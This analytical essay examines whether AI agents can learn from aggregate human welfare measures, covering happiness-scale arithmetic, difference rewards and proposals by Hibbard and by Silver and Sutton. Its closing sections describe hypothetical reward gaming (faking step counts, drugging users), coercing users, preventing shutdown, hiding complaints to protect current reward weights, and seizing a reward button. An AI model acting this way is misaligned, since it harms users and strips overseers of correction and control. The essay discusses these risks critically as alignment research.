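Averaging ladder answers assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that this assumption is unjustified. People who call themselves "not too happy", "pretty happy" or "very happy" reveal only which of three intervals their happiness falls into, and researchers then choose numbers for the intervals.

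| Town | Not too happy | Pretty happy | Very happy | Average with scores 1, 2, 3 | Average with scores 1, 4, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 10 | 80 | 10 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Borley | 30 | 30 | 40 | 2.1 | 3.5 |

Borley has the higher average happiness under the first set of scores and Ashby under the second, although nobody has changed their answer and both sets put the answers in the same order. Let $a$ be the distance from the lowest score to the middle one and $b$ the distance from the middle score to the highest. Ashby's average minus Borley's is then $0.2a - 0.3b$, because Ashby has 20 more people at or above the middle answer and Borley has 30 more at the top. Ashby's average is higher whenever $a$ is more than 1.5 times $b$, and we can't tell from the answers whether it is. If Ashby had also had more people at the top, both terms would have been positive, and no other scores that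 kept the answers in order could have put Borley ahead.

Bond and Lang's objection goes further, because people who give the same answer can still differ. A few ecstatic people among Borley's "very happy" could raise its true average a great deal. Researchers often deal with this by assuming that happiness in each group follows a bell-shaped normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. But if a scale $h$ fits the answers, so does $e^{ch}$ for any positive $c$, since it keeps everyone in the same order. On the new scale a group's average is

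$$e^{\,c\mu + c^2\sigma^2/2},$$

which increases with the spread $\sigma$ as well as with $\mu$. A group with a lower mean but a wider spread will therefore overtake the other once $c$ is large enough. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, the scale $-e^{-ch}$ reverses the ranking instead. On these assumptions the ranking is secure only when the two spreads are exactly equal, which almost never happens.

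In an earlier version of the paper, Bond and Lang (2014) showed that well-known findings depend on this choice, including whether men have become happier relative to women and whether Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods, made those families happier.

The main reply is Kaiser and Vendrik's *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?* (2020), which derives a test of whether any relabelling could reverse a given result. Relabelling could reverse the two towns' results, for example, but not a lead at both thresholds. Kaiser and Vendrik argue that when a reversal is possible, it requires people to use the scale in a strongly non-linear way, with some steps much larger than others, whereas evidence from economics and psychology suggests that people space their answers roughly evenly.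 However, *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) cites two other studies, by Schröder and Yitzhaki and by Bloem, that found reversals in real data.

The reply seems persuasive for large differences but much less so for small ones. The Finnish and Afghan averages alone imply that at least 62 per cent of Finns put themselves on step 5 or higher and that at most 29 per cent of Afghans did. Only a very strange scale could show Afghans as happier on average. Iceland and Denmark, at 7.540 and 7.539, could change places under almost any relabelling, and sampling error alone makes their order meaningless.

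Even if everyone spaces their answers evenly, one person's steps may be larger than another's, so their scores may still lack a common unit. Helliwell and colleagues find that Latin American countries score about 0.5 points higher than the six variables predict. Researchers have attributed this to close family and social ties. They may be right, but the same gap would appear if Latin Americans gave higher numbers to similar lives.

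### Adding up points and years

Some economists add up points of life satisfaction. A wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, is one point on a 0-to-10 scale for one person for one year. A course of therapy that raises 100 people's life satisfaction by half a point for two years produces 100 WELLBYs, and so does one that raises 10 people's by five points for two years. Of existing practices, this comes closest to the sum $\sum_i w_i(t)$, but it needs the assumption that Bond and Lang dispute. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* calls this assumption cardinal comparability, which means that a point is the same size everywhere on the scale and for everyone.

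Counting saved lives also requires choosing the step at which a life is neither better nor worse than no life. If that step is 0, an extra year for someone at Afghanistan's average adds about 1.4 WELLBYs. If it is 2, the same year subtracts about 0.6, and a programme that kept the person alive would count as harmful. A simple average avoids this choice, but it can rise when the unhappiest people die, because they no longer answer surveys.

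WELLBYs are calculated from existing survey answers, so they have the same delays and gaps as those surveys.

### Who answers, and when

The ladder is the best of these figures for a designer who wants to know how people think their lives are going, but its sample is small. Gallup's *State of the World's Emotional Health 2025* (2025) drew on more than 145,000 interviews across 144 countries and areas, or about one for every 55,000 people worldwide. Gallup aims to interview at least 1,000 people in most countries and at least 2,000 in large ones such as China, where each respondent represents more than half a million others.

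A random sample of 1,000 people is enough to estimate a national average, and it is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Gallup reports margins of error from 2.2 to 5.5 percentage points in 2025. A larger sample can be less accurate if the people in it don't represent the population. Sapien Labs' *Global Mind Health in 2025* (2026) has data from over 2.5 million people in 85 countries, all of them internet users. Rothwell and Srinivasan point out that in the same project's 2023 data, gathered through online advertisements, 58 per cent of respondents in Zimbabwe were graduates, compared with around 1 per cent of all adults there.

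Speed is a bigger weakness. Gallup interviews people in many countries once a year, over two to four weeks, and in some only every second year. By 2024 it had surveyed just 69 countries in every year since the poll began, according to William & Mary Libraries. Rothwell and Srinivasan say that Gallup never meant the poll to track monthly changes. The World Happiness Report averages three years of answers to reduce sampling error, so its March 2026 ranking includes interviews from early 2023. Afghanistan's score comes entirely from 2023 because Gallup could not interview there in 2024 or 2025. An agent that learned from the ranking would be responding partly to conditions three years out of date.

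Gallup interviews only civilians aged 15 and over who live in ordinary households. This excludes children under 15, who make up about a quarter of humanity, as well as prisoners, soldiers in barracks and residents of care homes. Gallup also skips areas too dangerous for its staff and some thinly populated islands, and it last surveyed Bhutan in 2015. The world averages that Helliwell and colleagues publish give each country equal weight, so Iceland counts for as much as India. Weighting countries by population would correct this, but it can't recover the answers of people who were never interviewed.

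Nobody can interview people who have not been born, and income and the HDI do not count them either. A generation could use up its fisheries and groundwater while its income, schooling and ladder scores all rose.

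## Could one agent learn from the total if it were published?

If everybody accepted one set of weights and a survey covered the whole world every year without delay, an agent could receive the world's average life satisfaction as its reward. To learn from it, the agent would have to tell which changes in the average its own actions caused.

### One agent's effect on the world average

A calculation with made-up but plausible inputs gives an idea of the difficulty. An agent helps one million people, and each of them then rates their life 0.1 points higher on the ladder from 0 to 10. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the world average rises by

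$$\delta = \frac{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.1}{8{,}200{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.000012.$$

Helliwell and colleagues print national scores to three decimal places, and this change would first show up in the fifth.

The imaginary agent's gain of 0.1 points per person is respectable, at almost half the effect of a cash transfer to someone in extreme poverty. Happier Lives Institute's *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026) puts that effect at about 0.09 standard deviations, which is a little over 0.2 points if people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.5.

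The figure of 2.5 is an assumption. *Age patterns in subjective well-being* found a standard deviation of 1.89 among 3,294 Americans, most of them middle-aged or older, and the spread across the world is probably wider, since national averages alone run from 1.4 to 7.8. For the number of interviews, take the 145,000 that Gallup (2025) reports. If these were a simple random sample of humanity, the standard error of the average, meaning the typical size of its sampling error, would be

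$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{145{,}000}} \approx 0.0066.$$

This is about 540 times the agent's effect. Averaging independent surveys divides the error by the square root of their number, so it would take about 540², or 290,000, annual surveys to bring the error down to the size of the effect. With the American standard deviation, it would take about 166,000. Even then the agent couldn't be confident that it had done any good. To compare years in which it acted with years in which it didn't, and for the difference to be twice its standard error, it would need about 2.3 million surveys from each kind of year.

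The 290,000 surveys would contain 42 billion interviews, about five for every person alive. Interviewing everyone once instead would eliminate sampling error, but people's answers also vary from day to day. If each person's answer typically differed by one point from their usual level, the average of 8.2 billion answers would still have an error of about 0.000011, nearly as large as the agent's effect.

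Real surveys are less precise than the formula suggests. In countries with face-to-face interviews, interviewers for Gallup's World Poll visit 100 to 125 clusters of households (Gallup, 2025). Neighbours tend to live in similar conditions, so ten interviews in one village provide less information than ten in different villages. The small samples in very large countries add to the error. In a world average that counted every person equally, China and India would make up about a third of the total. If each had 2,000 interviews, the error from those two countries alone would be about 0.013, and the number of surveys needed would rise above 1.2 million.

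The average also changes for reasons unrelated to the agent. Finland has about 5.6 million people, so a change of 0.02 points in the Finnish average alters the world total by slightly more than the agent does. Published figures smooth out both such changes and the agent's effect. Helliwell and colleagues note that averaging over three years mutes the effect of even cataclysmic events, and that the effect depends on when the interviews took place. An improvement that began just after the interviews would not show up until the following year, when only a third of it would enter the three-year average.

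If a system with a billion users raised each user's life satisfaction by 0.1 points, by contrast, the world average would rise by 0.012, almost twice the standard error in the simple calculation. A company might notice that rise, but its agent would still learn very little from it, because one annual number would have to serve as feedback on every answer the system had given to every user that year. The number would also arrive too early to reflect some effects, such as those of a chatbot's advice about which career to train for.

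The agent's actions may also be correlated with other causes of welfare, and more data does not solve this problem. Suppose an agent sends help wherever a flood has struck. Welfare falls in the places it helps, so a naive learner would conclude that help makes people worse off. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this as an old concern of economists, who mostly work with records of what people chose to do. Researchers in reinforcement learning have usually had what Rawat calls "simulator omnipotence": they own the process that generates the data and can easily run it millions of times. An agent acting in the real world cannot rerun events this way.

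An agent could avoid most of these difficulties with a randomised trial. If it helped 5,000 randomly chosen people and compared them with 5,000 others, a gain of 0.1 points would be twice the standard error of the comparison. The effect on each person is not especially small, but it disappears in the world average because that average also includes billions of people the agent did not affect.

### Subtracting everybody else

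David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer, two computer scientists then working at NASA, studied the same problem in systems of many learning machines. They wanted each machine to learn from its own reward so that together the machines raised a "world utility" $G$, a score for the whole system that the designer supplies. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) includes the example of an economy whose world utility is its average GDP over time. An outside observer chooses this measure, and nobody in the economy needs to care about it.

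The simplest design gives every agent $G$ itself as its reward. Wolpert and Tumer observe that in a large system the effects of one agent's actions on $G$ are "swamped" by everything else that goes into it. They measure this with a ratio called learnability,

$$\text{learnability} = \frac{\text{typical change in the reward when only this agent changes}}{\text{typical change in the reward when only the others change}}.$$

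If other causes move the world average by 0.01 in a year, the agent in the illustration has a learnability of about one in a thousand. Multiplying the reward by a million would not raise it, because the numerator and denominator of the ratio would grow by the same factor.

Their answer is to subtract from $G$ the part that the agent had nothing to do with. Researchers now usually call the result a difference reward. Write $z$ for the state of the whole system and $z_{-i}$ for the same state with agent $i$ taken out. Then

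$$D_i(z) = G(z) - G(z_{-i}).$$

The original name was "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees his town as it would have been without him.

Suppose the agent considers doing $a$ instead of $a'$. Its choice makes no difference to the second term, since that term describes a world without it. Therefore

$$D_i(a) - D_i(a') = G(a) - G(a'),$$

and whatever raises $D_i$ raises $G$ by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer call a system with this agreement in direction "factored". The noise is lower because most of what the other agents do appears in both terms and cancels.

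*Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* (Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer, 1999) removes the agent by setting everything the agent influences to a fixed value. The resulting state need not be one that could ever occur, so the designer does not have to work out what would have happened without the agent. But the designer does have to know the full state of the system, which parts of it the agent influences, and $G$. If any of the parts the agent influences are not fixed in the second term, that term changes with the agent's actions and the equation may no longer hold.

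For a total that is a plain sum of people's welfare, the difference reward takes a familiar form. Let $A$ be the set of people whose lives the agent affects. Everyone outside $A$ cancels, and fixing the welfare of everyone in $A$ contributes only a constant, which leaves

$$D = \sum_{i \in A} w_i - \text{constant}.$$

In the illustration, this is the total welfare of the million people the agent helped. If all 145,000 interviews were with them, the standard error would be at most 0.0066 and the effect would be 0.1, about fifteen times as large. Other causes, such as a bad harvest in their region, would still affect those people, but events elsewhere would no longer matter.

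The designer must then decide who belongs in $A$. For the tutoring agent, $A$ would have to include the rejected applicant as well as the pupil, and perhaps the patients whom one of the two will later treat. Anyone the designer omits has no effect on the reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid harming them. Subtracting a forecast of the world average without the agent from the published figure would avoid the need to draw up $A$, but the forecast would have to be accurate to about 0.00001 points to reveal what the agent did. The survey's own error would also remain, because subtraction cancels noise only when the same noise appears in both terms.

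A difference reward $D$ also inherits every fault in $G$. If $G$ gives some people too little weight, or rises when people report more happiness without being happier, $D$ will lead the agent to the same mistakes faster.

### A bar with seven nights

Wolpert and colleagues tested the method on a variant of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist Brian Arthur devised in 1994. In the original, as Challet and Marsili describe it in *Shedding light on El Farol*, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with room for 60, and nobody enjoys a crowd. If most of them go because they expect a quiet evening, the bar is crowded.

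The variant has 168 agents, each of which picks one of seven nights every week. A night with $x$ visitors adds

$$\phi(x) = x\,e^{-x/6}$$

to the world reward. This is highest at six visitors, where it equals about 2.2. Below six the bar is dull, and above six it becomes crowded. Seven nights with six visitors each would need only 42 agents, and the experiment has four times as many, so there is no way for everybody to have a good evening. The best arrangement puts six agents on each of six nights and the other 132 on the seventh, which becomes worthless. The total is then about 13.2. Spreading the agents evenly, 24 to a night, gives only about 3.1.

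Each agent kept an estimate of the reward for every night, adjusted the estimate after each visit, and usually chose nights with high estimates but sometimes tried others. The researchers compared three rewards: the world reward, the difference reward, and an equal share of the reward from the night the agent attended.

| Reward given to each agent | World reward in a typical run after 2,000 weeks | Weeks until the system settled at the best result |
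|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 13.05 | Fewer than 220 |
| World reward | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Equal share of the night's reward | 3.25 | Never; results worsened over time |

The equal share fails because it ignores the harm that a visitor does to others, even though it looks fair and the shares add up exactly to the world reward. An agent on the worthless night that joined one of the good nights as its seventh visitor would receive a share of $e^{-7/6}$, or about 0.31, so it goes, and so does everyone else in its position. Under the difference reward it would receive $\phi(7) - \phi(6)$, or about −0.03, because the night is worth slightly less with seven visitors than with six. Staying on the worthless night brings almost exactly zero, so it stays.

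Agents that received the world reward eventually reached the best arrangement, but it took them 6,500 weeks, or 125 years. In a second version, where only one night of the week counted, they needed 1,250 weeks, five times as long as agents with the difference reward. The gap widened with more agents, because each agent's contribution to the total became harder to find. The extra agents hardly affected learning with the difference reward.

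The experiment supports the claim that a shared total becomes harder to learn from as a system grows, and the problem appears with only 168 learners. It is weaker evidence that difference rewards would solve the problem for humanity. The researchers wrote the formula for $G$, and an agent needed only the attendance on its own night to compute its reward. The agents affected each other only through crowding, so removing one meant reducing a headcount by one. In society, one person's action changes what other people want and whom they meet, and nobody has a formula that turns attendance into welfare.

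The mathematical guarantee is also limited. When every agent is doing as well as it can, given what the others do, no single agent can raise $G$ by changing its behaviour, but several agents might still raise it by changing together.

The highest total requires most of the agents to get nothing, as the 132 on the worthless night do. Nobody minds this when the agents are programs, but a designer who used the same objective for people would have to decide whether the outcome was morally acceptable, and a difference reward doesn't help with that decision.

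### Worlds small enough to compute

Other researchers have trained a single AI planner on a score for a whole society by making the society very small. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, built a simulated economy in which a few AI workers gather wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for money. The workers differ in skill, and each learns to raise its own utility, which increases with income and decreases with labour. A planner sets income tax rates, and the simulation shares the revenue equally among the workers. The planner learns too, and its reward is equality multiplied by productivity,

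$$\left(1 - \frac{N}{N-1}\,\text{Gini}\right) \times \sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{income}_i,$$

where the Gini index is 0 when all incomes are equal and the first factor falls to 0 when one worker has everything.

Workers adapt to taxes, for example by earning less in a year when the rate on high incomes is high, so the planner has to learn while they are also learning. In the simulation, its taxes scored 16 per cent better on this product than the baselines, which included a well-known formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez. When human participants played a version of the game online, the AI's policy achieved only about the same balance of equality and productivity as the Saez formula.

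This planner could learn from a total because the computer calculated every income exactly and could rerun the economy under different taxes as often as necessary. The planner didn't need to find its effect in a survey. The researchers also chose the total, which was equality multiplied by productivity. Under that formula, a 10 per cent rise in one makes up for a fall of about 9 per cent in the other, and nothing in the simulated economy could show that this was the right exchange.

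*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) took the objective from votes instead. Four people play an investment game in which each receives some coins every round and decides how many to put into a common fund. In the most unequal games, one player receives 10 coins and the others 2 each. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a rule then divides it among the players. If the rule splits the fund equally, a player who puts in one coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, although the group gains 0.6. Each player is therefore tempted to keep their own coins and take a share of what the others contribute.

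The researchers trained artificial players to imitate how people had played and voted, then trained an AI to find a rule that these players would vote for. New human players tried both the AI's rule and a rival rule, then voted for one. The AI's rule won majorities against an equal split and against a rule that paid players in proportion to what they had put in. It took account of the share of their own coins that people contributed, so a poor player who gave most of a small endowment did well and a rich player who gave little did badly.

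With voting, the researchers don't have to write a welfare formula, and the voters have just played under both rules. But each player gets one vote however much they have at stake, so a rule that treats one player terribly can win if it is slightly better for the other three. The paper discusses this danger of majority tyranny. Players also learned within minutes what each rule did to them, whereas a voter judging a real tax system would wait years and see only part of its effects.

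Rawat's survey lists the need for accurate simulators as one of the limits on what reinforcement learning has achieved. The AI Economist needed simulated workers who respond to taxes, and Democratic AI needed artificial players who behave and vote like people. A planner for humanity would need a model of how eight billion people respond to its actions, including people who try to exploit it.

Some real systems do compute a total across many people while they run. Hall and colleagues cite internet traffic control, which shares capacity among users, the scheduling of phones at mobile base stations, and the allocation of air traffic slots. Another of their examples is crowded electricity grids. In California, grid operators turn away about 9 per cent of the potential output of new large-scale solar capacity. A controller could minimise the total power rejected, minimise the largest individual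 cut, or maximise the sum of the logarithms of the power it accepts from each producer. It can measure the result, compare it with the objective and correct its next decision within the same day.

These controllers work because their totals cover one resource, meters record it, and engineers understand how a decision changes the readings. The totals are in units of power or data. One household may barely notice losing an hour of solar income while another struggles to pay its rent, and the meter reading would be the same for both. Adding up such readings for every resource in the world would produce a record of who received what, which a designer would still have to convert into a measure of welfare.

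### Rewards that the agent never sees

People often pursue things they never observe, whereas the argument so far has assumed that an agent must receive the total to pursue it. In Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, Alice, who lives in Dominica, donates to the Against Malaria Foundation to save somebody in Africa. She will probably never see the result. She acts on a model of the world in which donations pay for protection against malaria and that protection saves lives.

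An agent can do the same by replacing the reward it can't see with its best estimate. If $h$ is the history of everything the agent has observed and $r(s)$ is the true reward in the hidden state $s$, the estimate is

$$\hat r(h) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(s) \mid h\,],$$

the average of the true reward over all the states that fit the observations, weighted by how likely each is. An agent that maximises this estimate also maximises the true reward it can expect. For the million people in the illustration, a trial with 10,000 participants might put the benefit at 0.1 points each. The agent could then credit itself with 100,000 points for reaching a million similar people, without ever looking for the change in the world average.

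The estimate can only be as good as the model behind it, and some models can never improve. Kosoy gives an example with two hidden states that look identical to the agent, only one of which carries a reward. Two hypotheses disagree about which action leads to the rewarded state. The agent sees the same thing however often it tries each action, so it can never find out which hypothesis is true. If it thinks the hypotheses are equally likely, it expects a reward of 0.5 whatever it does, even though the right action would bring 1 every time.

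To exclude such cases, Kosoy defines rewards on states that differ in what the agent would observe if it interacted with them. She proves that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives an unbiased estimate, meaning one that is correct on average. The experiment may be expensive or destructive. In one of her examples, an agent pulls levers to make paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look inside, but this jolts the machinery and ruins the paperclips, so it can look only occasionally. In another, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see every ball but doesn't know its reward until it has weighed one of each.

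Kosoy also proves a bound on regret, the difference between the reward the agent gets and what it would have got if it had understood the environment from the start. The bound shows that an agent can limit how much reward it loses while learning an invisible reward, but only under demanding conditions. The agent must be able to finish its experiments in a limited time on average, and no mistake may be irreversible. It must also be able to observe the full state of the environment, as the sorting robot can, although it may not know how that state determines its reward. An agent acting on all of humanity could easily make irreversible mistakes, and some experiments on welfare would last a lifetime.

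Given this result, an agent may be able to promote the world average even though the survey arithmetic shows that it cannot read its own effect from that average. It could learn from trials, interviews and medical records, and use a model to connect them to the welfare of people it never meets. Kosoy mentions asking humans questions as one way for such an agent to estimate its reward, to be used sparingly because questions take time. Each check would test one link in the model, such as whether a bed net prevents malaria or whether a year without malaria raises life satisfaction. An error in a link that nobody checks may persist indefinitely, since the published total is too noisy to reveal it.

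The weights between people are a harder case, like the two hidden states that look the same. No observation could show whether Ann's gains should count twice as much as Bo's, so the designer has to put the weights into the agent's model before it starts to learn.

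## Can sensors and outcomes near the agent stand in for the total?

A fitness coach that monitors one person's pulse can look for its effect in that person alone, rather than among eight billion people. If the user's resting heart rate falls during two months of training, the training is the most likely cause. Proposals from 2001 and 2025 base a reward on measurements like this one, taken close to the agent. The earlier proposal uses people's faces and voices, and the later one combines readings such as heart rates and exam results.

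### Machines that learn to recognise happiness

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) began with a fault in Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people and require them to obey. Because laws are always ambiguous, he worried that a machine far more intelligent than its makers would search them for loopholes, like a lawyer. He proposed shaping the goals that machines learn rather than giving them laws.

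Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then wire these recognisers into a much more intelligent machine as its reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. The intelligent machine would also learn to forecast people's happiness, health and wealth, and its reward would include these forecasts. It could then be rewarded for a good school without waiting 20 years for the results, although a wrong forecast could mislead it for that long.

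The sensors would be close to people, but Hibbard meant them to cover everybody. He expected intelligent machines to run in the servers behind every significant manufactured object and to hold conversations with billions of people at once. Such a machine would need a rule for combining what it reads from all those faces. Hibbard warned against averaging happiness, because that might reward the machine for the deaths of unhappy people.

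Hibbard suggested replacing the average with the love of a mother, who values each of her children and gives her energy to the one who needs it. This model is attractive, but it is not yet a rule that a machine could compute. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) came closer to one. Following John Rawls, Hibbard proposed that machines try to maximise the happiness of the least happy people. He also suggested that the machine keep counting people after they die, at the lowest possible value. An invented example with three people, on a scale from 0 to 10, shows why he needed both parts.

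| What happens | Dee | Eli | Flo | Average of the living | Lowest of the living | Lowest, with the dead at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 7 | 3 | 6.0 | 3 | 3 |
| Dee gains 2 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 6.7 | 3 | 3 |
| Flo gains 1 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 6.3 | 4 | 4 |
| Flo dies | 8 | 7 | – | 7.5 | 7 | 0 |

The average and the lowest score among the living are both highest when Flo dies. Only the last column is highest when the machine helps her. But once anyone has died of old age, the last column is 0 whatever the machine does, so it can no longer guide the machine's choices. A designer could fix this by comparing the next-lowest scores whenever the lowest are equal. Hibbard noticed a related problem, which is that a person whom nothing could console might take up all of the machine's attention. He thought designers should prevent this, and hoped that a superintelligence would be able to console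 everyone.

His 2005 essay also tries to limit what the machine does in pursuit of happiness. The machine should weigh long-term life satisfaction much more heavily than immediate pleasure, and should take more computing power for itself only if it predicts a net gain in human happiness. In 2001, he had already proposed that machines should have no interests of their own and should seek people's company only when people want it.

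To help the least happy, a machine has to compare people's levels of welfare, which here it infers from their faces. But people who are equally happy can differ in how much they smile. If the machine read every face the same way, it would spend its time helping a contented man who looks stern. It could learn each person's habits of expression, but the recordings would not show how happy the stern man is when he looks neutral, so somebody would have to judge that.

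### Smiles or happiness?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, objected that Hibbard's machines might learn to recognise smiles instead of happiness. Suppose engineers train the recogniser on 10,000 photographs, and nearly all the happy people in them are smiling. The rules "this person is happy" and "this person is smiling" then give almost the same answers, so the engineers can't tell from the training data which rule it has learned.

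This might not matter much while the machine only sorts photographs, but it matters once the machine acts to raise its reward, because it will then look for whatever gets the strongest response from the recogniser with the least effort. If the recogniser has learned to detect mouths, building a factory for smiling dolls is easier than making a population happy. The machine's search leads it to exactly the cases where the two rules disagree, which the photographs left out.

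Hibbard had seen the claim about smiling dolls in online discussions. He replied that it is absurd to assume people recognise human beings and their happiness more accurately than a superintelligence would. He added that people constantly relearn how to read the expressions of those who matter to them, and that machines would also have to keep relearning their classifications, especially as technology changes human bodies.

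The part about accuracy seems to be about the wrong thing. A superintelligent machine would certainly know that a doll feels nothing, but knowing this does not change its reward, which comes from the recogniser. The part about relearning is better, and departs from the fixed wiring of 2001. If people keep correcting the recogniser, and the machine can't influence what they tell it, then they would label the first dolls "not happy" and the reward for making them would disappear. If the machine supplies its own labels, nothing corrects the original mistake. Hibbard later turned from recognising happiness to modelling each person's values.

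### A reward built from measured consequences

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turn to sensors for a different reason. They want agents to exceed human abilities, and they think relying on human judges prevents this. Experts usually rate a health agent's advice before anyone has followed it, so an agent trained on their ratings can't discover advice that works but that experts underrate. Silver and Sutton therefore propose grounded signals, which measure what happened after the agent acted. They list dozens, including profit, hunger, exam results, energy use and carbon dioxide levels. A person's report can also be grounded if it describes a consequence, such as how a cake tasted when they ate it.

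A single reward signal would produce an agent with a single purpose, but Silver and Sutton want an agent that can serve whatever goal a user has. They propose a neural network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs the reward as a single number. The network might compute the reward from heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or from exam results if the user asks for help with Spanish.

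The simplest version of the fitness reward would be a weighted sum,

$$r_\theta = \theta_1 x_1 + \theta_2 x_2 + \theta_3 x_3,$$

where $x_1$ is the fall in resting heart rate in beats per minute, $x_2$ is the extra sleep per night in hours, and $x_3$ is the extra steps per day in thousands. Suppose all three weights start at 1 and the agent can recommend one of two plans. Hard running would give readings of 4, −1 and 8, for a reward of 11. Walking and early nights would give 2, 1 and 4, for a reward of 7. The agent recommends running.

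After a month the user is exhausted and reports a satisfaction of 3 out of 10. The network then changes the weights, say to 1, 4 and 0.5. Running now earns 4 − 4 + 4 = 4 and walking earns 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, so the agent recommends walking instead. Silver and Sutton call this two-level optimisation. At the lower level, the agent learns to increase $r_\theta$ from readings that arrive all day. At the upper level, the network adjusts $\theta$ to increase the user's satisfaction, so a few reports from the user can direct a great deal of learning.

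The same mechanism is their main answer to worries about safety. If an agent told to make paperclips noticed that people were becoming concerned, the network could change the reward long before the factories covered the Earth. They compare this to people revising the targets they set for each other when someone games those targets. They also say that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

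### Paint shakers and forced exercise

Steven Byrnes, who works full time on how to give reinforcement learning agents safe motives, replied at length within weeks. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees that powerful AI will probably learn from experience but thinks the proposed rewards would make it dangerous.

In his simplest example, the reward depends on the steps that a wearable tracker records, and the agent can do well by taking the tracker from the user and attaching it to a paint shaker. With the revised weights above, a shaker that registers 100,000 extra steps a day earns 50 points, against 8 for the walking plan. If the network reduced the weight on steps to zero, drugging the user to sleep for eight extra hours would still earn 32 points. As long as a signal has any weight, the agent gains from anything that inflates its reading.

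Forced exercise is a different kind of failure, because the steps and the fall in the user's heart rate would be real. A sufficiently powerful agent could force its user to train for ever by threatening to kill them, and stop them from switching it off. In the Spanish example, an agent with five years to prepare its pupil might accumulate money by any means available, in case it needed to hire tutors or bribe the examiner.

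These examples leave out the upper level, where the user can complain. Byrnes makes two arguments about that level. First, if the network is choosing coefficients for 100 signals and every combination would make a powerful agent behave dangerously, a clever way of choosing among them cannot help. He calls this range of choices a "100-dimensional snake pit". Second, the user's satisfaction is also a sensor reading. Silver had said on a DeepMind podcast that a system whose overall goal was human well-being would respond to people's signals of distress and happiness, though he did not claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that an agent could force people to give happy signals, or alter people so that they give them. Hibbard's plan met a similar objection 20 years earlier.

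The claim about the snake pit depends on the word "every". Byrnes supports it with examples and a challenge to write down a reward that he cannot game, which do not prove it. But the examples are easy to produce, and the burden of proof seems to lie with anyone who wants to deploy a powerful agent on the assumption that some combination is safe.

### When the agent resists correction

Byrnes accepts that correction works well today. If an agent does something unwanted, its programmers switch it off, change the reward or the training environment, and try again. He expects this to fail once agents can plan around it.

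The fitness weights show where a motive to resist could come from. With the original weights, running earns 11 points a month and walking earns 7. Suppose an agent judges the future by those weights and foresees that a complaint will change them and lead it to recommend walking. Preventing the complaint is then worth 4 points a month to the agent, and it could try to do that by arguing with the user, hiding the exhaustion or promising that next month will be easier.

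People do something similar when they refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would feel rewarding, but they judge it by their current values, and they don't want to become someone who values the drug. Some alcoholics take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. This is admirable from the person's point of view, but a programmer who relies on changing an agent's values would not want the agent to protect those values so carefully.

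Silver and Sutton could answer that their agent has a different objective. In a footnote, they allow that the user's feedback may be seen as the overall reward, with the weighted signals only a means to it. An agent that pursues this feedback has no reason to protect the current weights on the signals, since new weights bring better feedback, but it does have a reason to control the feedback. So the design has to prevent the agent from resisting new weights if it pursues the current weighted signals, and from manipulating the feedback if it pursues the feedback.

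One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that Silver might defend the proposal by saying that alignment is an ordinary engineering problem and that researchers will have time to work on it before any AI can do irreparable damage. Byrnes responded that nobody knows whether the problem has a solution until somebody finds one. Much depends on how suddenly agents become able to defeat correction. If they first try it clumsily, the attempts would serve as warnings, though Byrnes fears that companies would train away the visible symptoms and carry on.

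Another commenter said that human feedback solves the problem in these examples. During training, an agent too weak to coerce anybody would receive complaints whenever it tried, and would learn not to. Byrnes compared this to saying that a chess program that learns early that losing the queen is bad will never discover a queen sacrifice. An agent able to run a company must be good at finding strategies that its early experience seemed to rule out. The analogy shows that early lessons may not last. But a chess program keeps receiving evidence that sacrifices win games, while an agent that has never successfully coerced anyone would have to work out for itself that it now can.

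A third defence was that gaming the reward makes agents useless, so companies will have to solve the problem before they can build anything very capable. Byrnes thought companies could put off solving it for a while by delivering the reward with a button. The owner tells the agent to earn a billion dollars, waits until the money is in the bank and the lawyers have checked where it came from, and then presses the button. This would produce profitable agents without making them care about anybody, and it would work until an agent could seize the button. Byrnes added that the method would not work for research that people can't reliably check, because the agent would learn to produce whatever convinced them.

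He also limits his prediction to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning. A language model first learns to imitate human text, and he thinks it picks up much of ordinary human decency that way. How well that decency survives heavy reinforcement learning is uncertain. The OpenAI model that Højmark and colleagues tested began as a language model, yet it became more sensitive to the grader during training.

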